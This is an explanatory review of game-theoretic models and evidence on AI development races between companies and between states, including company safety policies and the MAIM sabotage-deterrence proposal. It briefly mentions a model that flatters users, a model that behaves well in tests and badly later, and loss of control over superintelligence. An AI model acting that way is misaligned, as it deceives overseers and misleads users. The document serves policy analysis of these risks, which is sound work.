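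Both results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risk, but they are less likely to win when there are more teams. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent. Full knowledge can also be safer than partial knowledge when skill matters little and the teams don't much mind losing. If μ and enmity are both 0.2, two teams that know only their own capability have an 89 per cent chance of disaster, compared with 67 per cent if they know each other's.

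*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models a race between states. It finds that rivals that learn about each other may relax if they discover they are far apart, or compete harder if they discover they are close. The paper also finds that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

More competitors can also lower safety even when the industry's total resources stay the same. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that share a fixed pool of resources, with each splitting its share between speed and safety. When more companies share the pool, more of it goes to speed and less to safety. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Racing can still be rational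 for each company, because one that dropped out would still face the danger from its rivals and would have no chance of reaching AGI first.

### When racing is the better choice

Cutting corners on safety is sometimes better for the competitors as a group. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who copy whichever strategy has done best. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but loses everything with probability p. When the final prize is large and close, safe development is better for the group if p is greater than 1 − 1/s, because the extra speed then no longer makes up for the losses. But the developers end up choosing safety only if p is above the higher threshold of 1 − 1/(3s).

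If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, developers as a group do best by taking the risk when the chance of disaster is below 33 per cent. Above 78 per cent, the danger makes them careful without any rule. Between these thresholds, they would all be better off if everyone worked safely, but they copy the unsafe developers because the unsafe developers win. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this middle range. They count only the developers' own gains and losses, so their conclusion doesn't follow for a disaster that also kills people outside the industry.

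Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a model where two companies can react to each other. Each company chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change its speed at any time. Safety research, which neither company controls, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety research has reached. Above that level, both companies risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

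Two companies that race instead of pacing themselves at speed g each gain an extra 1 − g of capability per unit of time. The rival's gain cancels part of each company's own, so profits grow faster by only (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard above the safe level is constant and lower than this, both companies do better by racing, and they cannot sustain joint pacing.

Now suppose that a leader expects its rival to race whatever happens. By slowing to speed g, the leader gives up its own growth and gets nothing in return from the rival. This costs (1 − g)α, and it is worth doing only if the hazard is higher still. Between the two cutoffs, each company will pace if it expects the other to pace and race if it expects the other to race. If α is 2 and β is 1, the three regions are:

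| Speed of safety research (g) | Hazard at which racing is the only outcome | Hazard at which either can happen | Hazard at which racing no longer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.9 | Below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because a company gives up less by keeping to its speed. A higher hazard also helps, because companies do not want to lose their profits. This calculation leaves out everyone else's losses, so a hazard too low to make two companies slow down could still be far higher than the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that companies that cared about those losses would find pacing easier.

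In the middle region, both companies would rather pace, but each has to trust the other to do the same. In one of the paper's examples, a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profits, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would have earned by racing from the start.

Some company heads describe their own position similarly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if all his competitors paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei agreed but added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. Support for a pause is easy to express when no such agreement exists. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange as the starting point for an earlier model.

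Even two companies that trust each other may not pause if capability is already far ahead of safety. While they waited for safety research to catch up, they would give up too much growth and remain exposed to the hazard, so in the model they keep racing. An agreement to pace development is therefore easier to reach before a gap opens.

### What hidden progress does to restraint

Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and their rivals may not know how good it is. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag between developing a model and deploying it. Before its rival finds out, a company that secretly starts racing gains a lead of 1 − g for each unit of the lag. The rival can then start racing too, but it cannot take that lead away.

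With the figures above for α and β, a g of 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the paper's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive. That lag is about 0.09 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.6 and about 0.61 at 0.9. Pacing does not survive at all when the hazard is below 0.5. It survives any lag at a hazard of 1 or more, because even a successful cheat would be risking too much. Hidden capability therefore matters most when the hazard is between 0.5 and 1.

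Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their internal progress. Rivalry can interfere with this, as it did when Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's October 2026 assessment to keep it from competitors. An evaluator can still be useful if rivals trust its verdict without seeing the evidence, but this requires more trust than if they could check the evidence themselves.

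More transparency can make things worse, even in a model where companies respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, stopping is permanent, and a company learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is too long, both companies can rationally race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that the other would never stop. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster in every equilibrium. If trust is moderate, faster detection can at first increase the danger, because each company would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Both have a reason to stop at once only when detection becomes faster still.

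### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan tries to quantify the difference between racing and restraint. The model covers the "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to devote to capability research. Arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the stakes of all three.

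Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, while a common rule that served their joint interest would stretch it to 69 months. The racing laboratories go too fast for two reasons. Speed takes the prize away from somebody else, which is a gain for the winner but not for the industry. Each laboratory also counts only a third of the hazard that its own research adds, because the other two bear the rest. Gan removes these causes separately:

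| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest for the prize achieves 63 of these points, or 91 per cent of the reduction. But if the laboratories already count all the hazard they add, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the shared hazard reinforce each other. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the reduction. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe under racing from 75 to 25 per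 cent, this average falls to 44 per cent, so the shared hazard then accounts for more of the reduction than the contest does.

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are scenario values from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not measurements or findings of the model. Gan also sets the contest just strong enough to produce the assumed 50 per cent share for capability research, so part of the contest's large share follows from that assumption. No strength of contest can produce the 50 per cent share if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months or the chance of catastrophe under racing is below about 12 per cent.

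The common rule is also more extreme than "69 months" makes it sound. It nearly halts capability research, cutting it to 0.06 per cent of computing power. Progress continues mainly because computing power doubles every six months, growing almost 2,900-fold over 69 months. If the laboratories may delay the end of the takeoff by no more than a year, the best common rule leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe.

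Restraint by one laboratory reduces the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If only one of the three adopts the 0.06 per cent share, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. Spending more on safety is also much less effective without a common rule. When Gan raises safety's share of computing power from 5 to 25 per cent at every laboratory, the racing laboratories respond by putting 75 per cent into capability research. The chance of catastrophe is then 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent under a common rule with the same safety spending. By this reasoning, the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race, because it commits six companies to safety audits but does not limit their speed.

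The most surprising result is that if every laboratory immediately publishes every capability finding, they all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule, without being ordered to. No laboratory can get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each finding also moves all the laboratories forward together, so a laboratory's own research raises the danger for all of them equally, and each one weighs the danger against the benefit as it would under the rule. People often expect open publication to speed up a race instead, since each laboratory can build on the others' discoveries.

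Real publication would fall well short of this. A delay of a few months would restore part of the advantage of moving fast, as would any research that a laboratory kept to itself. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the findings without joining the arrangement, and criminals or terrorists, who could misuse published methods. The result explains why secrecy makes racing attractive, but it is a poor predictor of what would happen if one company put its latest AI model online.

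### How people behave in a laboratory race

All these models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave. They paired participants recruited online to act as two companies developing a technology. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in every round, 2.4 or 2 compared with 1 or 0.6 for Safe, depending on the other player's choice.

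The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player who had moved farther won 100 points, or the two shared them if they were level. But the winner, unlike the loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the version of the game. In the 90 per cent version, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time therefore had a 45 per cent chance of losing everything.

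The experiment supported neither hypothesis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and their attitudes to risk, as measured by a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices. Players chose Unsafe somewhat more often when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, a version the researchers added later.

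The rules may help to explain why the higher risk made so little difference. If a race lasts nine rounds and both players always choose Safe, each expects about 59 points. A single Unsafe choice would put one player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even in the 90 per cent version, that choice carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback, so the player's expected score rises to about 99 points. When such a small lead decides who wins the prize, even a severe penalty for constant recklessness does little to deter an occasional risk.

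The remaining findings come from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high after the other player had chosen Unsafe as after the other player had chosen Safe. This fits the idea that one competitor's carelessness spreads to others, although the data show only an association.

The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but in the full statistical analysis this pattern appears only in some situations. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, and each step behind raised them correspondingly. This effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. After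 a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimates instead link being ahead with more risk. In an analysis that combined all situations, race position had no clear effect. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that people copy a careless rival than that falling behind makes them careless.

The experiment also differs greatly from a race between AI companies. Its players were strangers making quick decisions for small stakes, and a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. A loss of control over AI could harm everybody, which gives a company more reason to want every company to be careful, but it would still bear only part of the harm from its own carelessness. The researchers also kept the level of competition constant, so they could not measure its effect.

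Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and extended it to up to five players. Each model behaved differently, and adding players had no consistent effect. Some models could recite the rules but could not keep track of the race or work out what a choice was worth. Rewording the game without changing its rules could change their later choices. These results are weak evidence about how companies behave, but they are a reason to be wary of using simulated players in place of people.

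### What companies have done

Companies take rivals' conduct into account in their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for and guards against dangerous capabilities. The new version allowed the company to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

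Other companies had similar clauses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. The policy's reasoning was that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would then be small. Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation if it lowered the safeguards. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 said its adoption of some measures could depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

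A reasonable argument for such clauses is that one company's refusal to give dangerous help prevents little harm if anyone can already get that help from a competitor's model. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because a second poorly controlled system adds its own danger. The clauses also let the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. Armstrong and colleagues describe how each team might cut its safety a little in response to the others' cuts, until none gains by cutting further. OpenAI's conditions would slow such a decline, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

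In February 2026, Anthropic revised its 2023 policy, which had committed the company to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. *Time* reported that the new version dropped this unconditional promise, and that Anthropic would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that stopping while competitors were "blazing ahead" would not help anyone.

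This is close to the formula D/e, in which a leader with no lead takes no safety precautions. It also matches how a company in the middle region of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* would behave if it expected its rivals to race. Anthropic's decision shows that a company founded to make AI safe did not think it could keep a demanding promise that its rivals had not made. It does not prove that the company became less careful in its daily work, and Anthropic published more about its plans and risks under the new policy.

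Testing provides more direct evidence. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given its staff and outside testers only days to examine some new models, down from months. People familiar with the work blamed competitive pressure. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts may be true, because automated tests can quickly repeat known checks but are less likely to find dangers that nobody has thought of. METR also noted that it had examined OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time before the model's release that month.

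Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. People outside the company therefore could not examine the safety test results before the public began using the model, although the tests themselves may have been finished before the release.

Competition can also improve safety. As Arbel and Tokson point out, customers value reliability, so a company may lose business over a fault that users can see. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people and agreed with almost anything they said. It withdrew the version within days, after many complaints. OpenAI later admitted that some expert testers had felt something was slightly wrong before the release, but that it had gone ahead because users in trials liked the new version. The wish to please users thus helped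 cause the fault as well as correct it, and OpenAI acted quickly because the fault was obvious.

Rivals also have good reason to look for one another's mistakes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published the results, including faults. In July 2025, researchers from both companies criticized xAI for releasing Grok 4 without any safety documentation. xAI published a safety document for the model the following month, though nobody outside xAI knows whether the criticism was the reason.

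Safety policies spread from one company to another. Anthropic published the first in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published their own. Anthropic had hoped for this, and called it a "race to the top". But governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so competition was not the only cause.

In these cases, competition helps when customers, journalists or rivals can tell a safe product from an unsafe one. It is less likely to help with the faults that matter most for controlling a superintelligence, since a model that behaved well in tests and badly later would look like a good product until it was too late. The records cannot show how large either effect is, because no comparable company has developed frontier models without rivals. Nobody knows, for example, how long OpenAI would have tested o3 without competitors.

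### How far the conclusions depend on the assumptions

The models differ in what companies can do and what they can learn:

| Model | Can companies react to one another? | Effect of more competitors | Effect of more openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | No, they choose safety once | Usually raises the risk | Usually raises the risk |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Yes, at any time | Only two companies | Makes pacing easier |
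| Gan | No, they choose a constant research share | Raises the total risk in the cases calculated | Removes the reason to race if publication is complete and immediate |

The disagreement about openness is smaller than it looks, because each model concerns a different kind of information. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice. No team can promise to be careful in return for a rival's care, so the leader can use the information only to judge how fast it must move to stay ahead. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a company learns whether its rival is keeping to an agreed pace and can respond if the rival cheats. In Gan's model, laboratories share their discoveries. A policy that reveals who is ahead, without giving anyone a way to agree on a pace, could therefore make a race worse, though the same disclosure could be valuable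 once an agreement exists.

The claim that more competitors make the industry as a whole more dangerous is fairly robust. It holds in most versions of *Racing to the Precipice*, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach it in a different way. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent with two racing laboratories, 75 per cent with three, and 81 per cent with four or five. Each laboratory does not necessarily become less careful, however. In Gan's model, laboratories may slow down as their number grows if each one adds its own hazard instead of taking a share of a fixed total. The total risk still rises in all the cases calculated, because more laboratories could have an accident.

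A large prize for finishing first makes the race more dangerous in nearly every model. This prize is why enmity matters in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and it accounts for much of the speed in Gan's results. If several companies could do well whatever order they finished in, each would have less to gain from cutting corners on safety. Evidence that leads in AI tend to be short-lived is therefore mildly reassuring. But a company that believes the first superintelligence will decide everything will race even if that belief is wrong.

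All the models also assume that faster development means less safety, or at least more danger, and this is the assumption most open to challenge. If better safety work made systems more capable, or if customers reliably refused unsafe ones, a company could win by being careful. The records from 2025 and 2026 suggest that being careful does help companies compete when faults are visible, but that they still treat testing and pauses as competitive disadvantages. The assumption is therefore too simple for ordinary products, but more plausible for precautions against a danger that has not yet appeared.

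The companies in these models also agree about how large the hazard is. Real companies do not, as the wide range of estimates among researchers suggests. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two companies that both believed the hazard was high would slow down without any agreement. If one believed it was low, that company would see only racing as worthwhile, and the other would have to decide how to respond to a rival that would not slow down. Better evidence about the danger could then encourage restraint more than a better agreement would, if it convinced the least worried company.

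## Why states race and when stopping would serve them better

A government has more to fear from losing an AI race than a company does, because it might lose the ability to defend itself rather than just customers. That fear is the main argument for racing, but some of the people who take it most seriously conclude that states would do better to stop.

### The case for racing

The best-known case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). It argues that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, that the United States and its allies must get it before an authoritarian rival does, and that only a large lead would give them time to make it safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes Aschenbrenner's work as reportedly influential in US policy circles.

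Aschenbrenner's main military example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects vast numbers of automated researchers to make a century of military progress in less than ten years. At that rate, a state two or three years ahead in superintelligence would be at least 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons. He thinks this would be enough to overcome even a nuclear deterrent. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage missiles on the ground, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained.

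Aschenbrenner feared what a dictatorship would do with such power. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police, who could rebel. Robots that always obeyed would remove that danger, and the regime might last forever. He expected China to become a formidable competitor once its leaders understood the stakes. In a decade, China had added about as much electrical capacity as the United States has in total, and security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal the algorithms it lacked.

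Aschenbrenner argues that a longer lead would leave more time for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that it could trust its systems, but with only two months it would almost certainly rush ahead. He considers a treaty fanciful because any government that understood the danger would also understand what it could gain, and would fear that the other side was about to break out of it.

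Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that this reasoning also assumes that AGI is feasible soon and that some other state is racing or likely to race, since without a rival there is no need to hurry.

### How well the case holds up

The Gulf War is a poor guide to a war between nuclear powers. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the coalition could tolerate some failures. Aschenbrenner also mentions an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders stopped about 99 per cent of some 300 missiles and drones. If all had carried nuclear warheads, the three or so that got through could each have destroyed a city. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. A country also has to manufacture what its AI invents, and a state two years ahead might have excellent designs but few finished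 weapons.

These objections do not rule out a decisive advantage, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could invent. But they mean an attacker would need near-perfect success against thousands of targets, including some it might not know about, and a government could hardly be confident of that in advance.

It is reasonable to fear permanent dictatorship, including in the country that wins the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a system able to defeat every foreign army would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. A crash program would have to move quickly and in secret, so legislators and courts would have little chance to supervise it. Katzke and Futerman still prefer American to Chinese dominance as long as the United States remains a democracy, but an American victory would make that condition harder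 to meet.

A large lead would give a careful government more time. However, Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has sought global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government willing to use its lead to work on safety, and a rival that will wait while it does.

### The security dilemma

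A security dilemma arises when the measures one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The other state responds in kind, which alarms the first, and both can end up in greater danger even though neither wanted to attack. AI is likely to produce such dilemmas because a data center looks much the same from outside whether its models are used to design medicines or weapons.

Racing is supposed to prevent only one of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues describe, which is losing the race. At most one side can win, and if the United States speeds up, that doesn't guarantee it will be the winner. It may instead persuade China to enter a race it had not yet joined.

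An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Governments can count a rival's missiles but can't reliably measure its AI capabilities, so both sides might enter a war expecting to win. One of them might not know that hackers had already compromised its defenses. A state that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which the United States and China could already fight over.

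Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a state would deliberately start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they seem unlikely to attack a nuclear power over computer research that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if they saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war to prevent a much smaller shift in power than superintelligence could bring.

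A government may knowingly accept the third danger, loss of control. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials who think this way might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control. Speeding up can therefore make a state less likely to lose the race but worsen the other two dangers.

### A disaster that does not deter

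It seems natural that states would become more careful as the possible disaster grew. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a model in which they do not. Two states are able to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the race. The AI is safe with probability π and is then worth V, of which the second state gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state D. Deployment costs the first state I. The two expected payoffs are:

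first state = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

second state = SπV − (1 − π)D

Suppose the winner takes everything, so S = 0, and let V = 3, π = 0.8, D = 20 and I = 1. The state that deploys has an expected payoff of 2.4 − 4 − 1 = −2.6, and the state that comes second has an expected payoff of −4. Both expect to lose, but a state loses less by deploying than by letting its rival deploy. If the catastrophe is five times as bad, the payoffs fall to −18.6 and −20. Deploying is still better by 1.4 because the catastrophe lowers both payoffs by the same amount.

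In this example, a state prefers to go first whenever V is above 1.25, but it can expect to gain from deploying only if V is above 6.25. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the catastrophe is five times as bad, the region runs from 1.25 to 26.25, so a worse disaster widens the range in which a state may deploy without expecting to gain.

A state that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an even stronger reason to hurry. If, in the original example, it gives itself an 80 per cent chance of a safe result and its rival only 70 per cent, coming second is worth −6, and going first is better by 3.4 instead of 1.4. Such a state would go first even if the AI were worth nothing, just to stop the rival from deploying a more dangerous one. This motive grows with the size of the possible disaster. Both states can have it at once, since each can believe that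 its own safety work is better.

For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller accident would end the race. It might convince leaders that a catastrophe would be terrible, but they would still fear coming second. Sharing the gains would be more effective. If the loser received 44 per cent of the winner's gains, neither state in the example would want to deploy first until V reached 11.25, the point at which deployment benefits the two together. A penalty of twice the cost of the catastrophe, imposed on the state that deployed, would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could put up that much money for a global disaster, and a promise to share would be at least as hard to enforce on a state as on a company.

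### A disaster that makes states stop

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues reach a more hopeful result in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). In their model, two states each choose once whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, its AI has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Pausing makes a state less likely to win, but its AI is safe if it does. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − W to the loser, where W measures how much winning matters. If there is a catastrophe, both states lose C.

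The model also has a measure of technological uncertainty, σ. When σ is small, a slight advantage in speed nearly decides the race. Between two equally capable states, a state that races against one that pauses wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−0.15/σ)),

which is about 82 per cent when σ is 0.1. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

Suppose that the winner takes everything, so W is 1 and losing safely is worth 0. If the rival pauses, a state expects 0.5 from pausing and 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C) from racing. If the rival races, it expects 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C from pausing and 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C from racing. The results for three values of C are:

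| Cost of catastrophe (C) | Rival pauses: pause | Rival pauses: race | Rival races: pause | Rival races: race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.572 | 0.060 | 0.275 | Both race |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.082 | −0.431 | −0.325 | Each copies what it expects of the other |
| 10 | 0.500 | −0.531 | −1.044 | −1.075 | Both pause |

When C is above about 1.59, a state prefers to pause if its rival does. Above about 8.86, it prefers to pause even if its rival races. Between these values, both states want a joint pause, but each has to trust the other to pause.

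C measures how much worse a catastrophe would be than losing to the rival. A government that regards defeat as no better than extinction has a C of 0 and will race. One that thinks defeat would be tolerable, but extinction would not, has a high C. Both thresholds fall when winning matters less, to about 0.3 and 3.9 if W is 0.5. They also fall when the technology is less predictable, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances of winning less. If σ is 0.2 and W is still 1, they are about 0.8 and 2.2.

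The model partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument about a lead. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. It prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once C is above 1.35. The weaker state keeps racing until C reaches 3.56, because a careful leader gives it a chance to catch up. If C is 3, only the leader pauses. If C is 5, both pause without having to trust each other, whereas two evenly matched states would need trust.

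"Pausing" has an unusual meaning here, because a state that pauses can still win. If both states pause, one of them eventually gets a perfectly safe superintelligence. The calculation therefore supports careful development more than a permanent ban, under which neither state would get one.

Roussel and colleagues argue that people increasingly see loss of control as harmful. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the 28 countries that acknowledged catastrophic risks at the Bletchley summit the same year. This is good evidence of public concern, but weaker evidence of the value of C that leaders would use in a crisis, when defeat might seem closer and more real than a catastrophe no one has experienced.

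### What the two models disagree about

In Tan's comparison, a state that waits is certain that its rival will deploy. Suppose instead that the rival deploys with probability q, and that both states get 0 if neither deploys. In the example with D at 20, waiting is worth −4q and deploying is still worth −2.6, so deploying is better only if q is above 65 per cent. When D is 100, q has to be above 93 per cent. So a bigger disaster does deter a state from deploying, as long as its rival might hold back.

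Tan defends the assumption by saying that the model describes a race already under way, in which the rival accelerates by default. Roussel and colleagues let both states choose before either has committed. Near the end of the race, stopping may therefore look pointless to a government that could have stopped safely early on. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent certain to race, but they consider such certainty implausible and add that a state's conduct affects its opponent's.

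The models also differ on whether one state's caution makes the world safer. In Tan's main model, the chance of catastrophe is the same whichever state deploys. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, it is 15 per cent if both evenly matched states race and about 12.3 per cent if one pauses, because the careful state may still win. When C is large enough, even this small reduction of 2.7 percentage points outweighs the loss of speed.

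A government that is sure its rival will deploy an equally dangerous system has no reason to wait, even if it knows exactly how much damage to expect. Better information about the rival's intentions could therefore change the government's choice more than a better estimate of the damage.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman test the case for racing by granting its assumptions. They suppose that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want above all to survive. Under these assumptions, a state would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, and might bomb the rival's data centers before the project was finished.

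They find three conditions under which the leader could avoid that danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing either, and the leader would have no reason to hurry. The leader might keep its progress secret, but a project of that size uses too much electricity and too many chips and people to hide easily. Or its rivals might think they could still win, but they would believe that only if the race were close, which would leave the leader no time for safety.

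Aschenbrenner wants a lead long enough to allow time for alignment work, but a longer lead gives a rival more reason to attack. The lead also disappears if the rival's spies can steal the leader's work, and if they can't, the rival may decide that force is its only option.

The conditions that would give one state a decisive advantage also make loss of control more likely. If capability rose gradually, other states could keep up and none would dominate. For one state to pull far ahead, capability would probably have to rise very quickly, which is when safety methods are most likely to fail.

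Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the choice as a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state does best by doing what its rival does. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it expects 10p from holding back and 1 + p from racing, so holding back is better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent.

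The low figure depends on the large gap between 10 and 2, which Katzke and Futerman chose. If joint restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 50 per cent. If racing alone were worth more than joint restraint, the states would be in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, supporters of racing see the situation this way. A government that considers loss of control unlikely and expects no attack may well agree.

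Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares only about its survival would race. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. By these estimates, waiting is twice as likely as racing to lead to the worst outcome. If inspections or better intelligence lowered the 20 per cent to 5, waiting would be the better choice, so such checks would not have to be perfect.

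The argument is strongest against people who want an all-out race because they expect complete dominance. It is weaker against a government that only wants to stay somewhat ahead in AI, which need not threaten any rival's survival. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. But a rival may not be able to tell which of the two the country is doing.

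### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his coauthors, who include former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also expect states to interfere with a rival's bid for dominance. They want to turn this into a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each state would threaten to disable any AI project that might let a rival dominate it or might escape control. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack because their victims could destroy them in return.

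States could begin by spying. An insider or a hacker could then quietly spoil a model's training, much as the Stuxnet worm was meant to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. If that failed, states could openly disrupt a data center's cooling or power supply. They could go further by striking the data center with missiles and, as a last resort, by threatening targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that sabotage is much easier than defense. No one can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long, and enemies could sabotage it during construction. They believe the great powers can already sabotage each other's projects in this way and need only recognize it. The result could be a stalemate that postpones superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*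 (2025) also suggests that such a regime may arise by default, and that the threat of sabotage alone might lead countries to avoid provocative projects.

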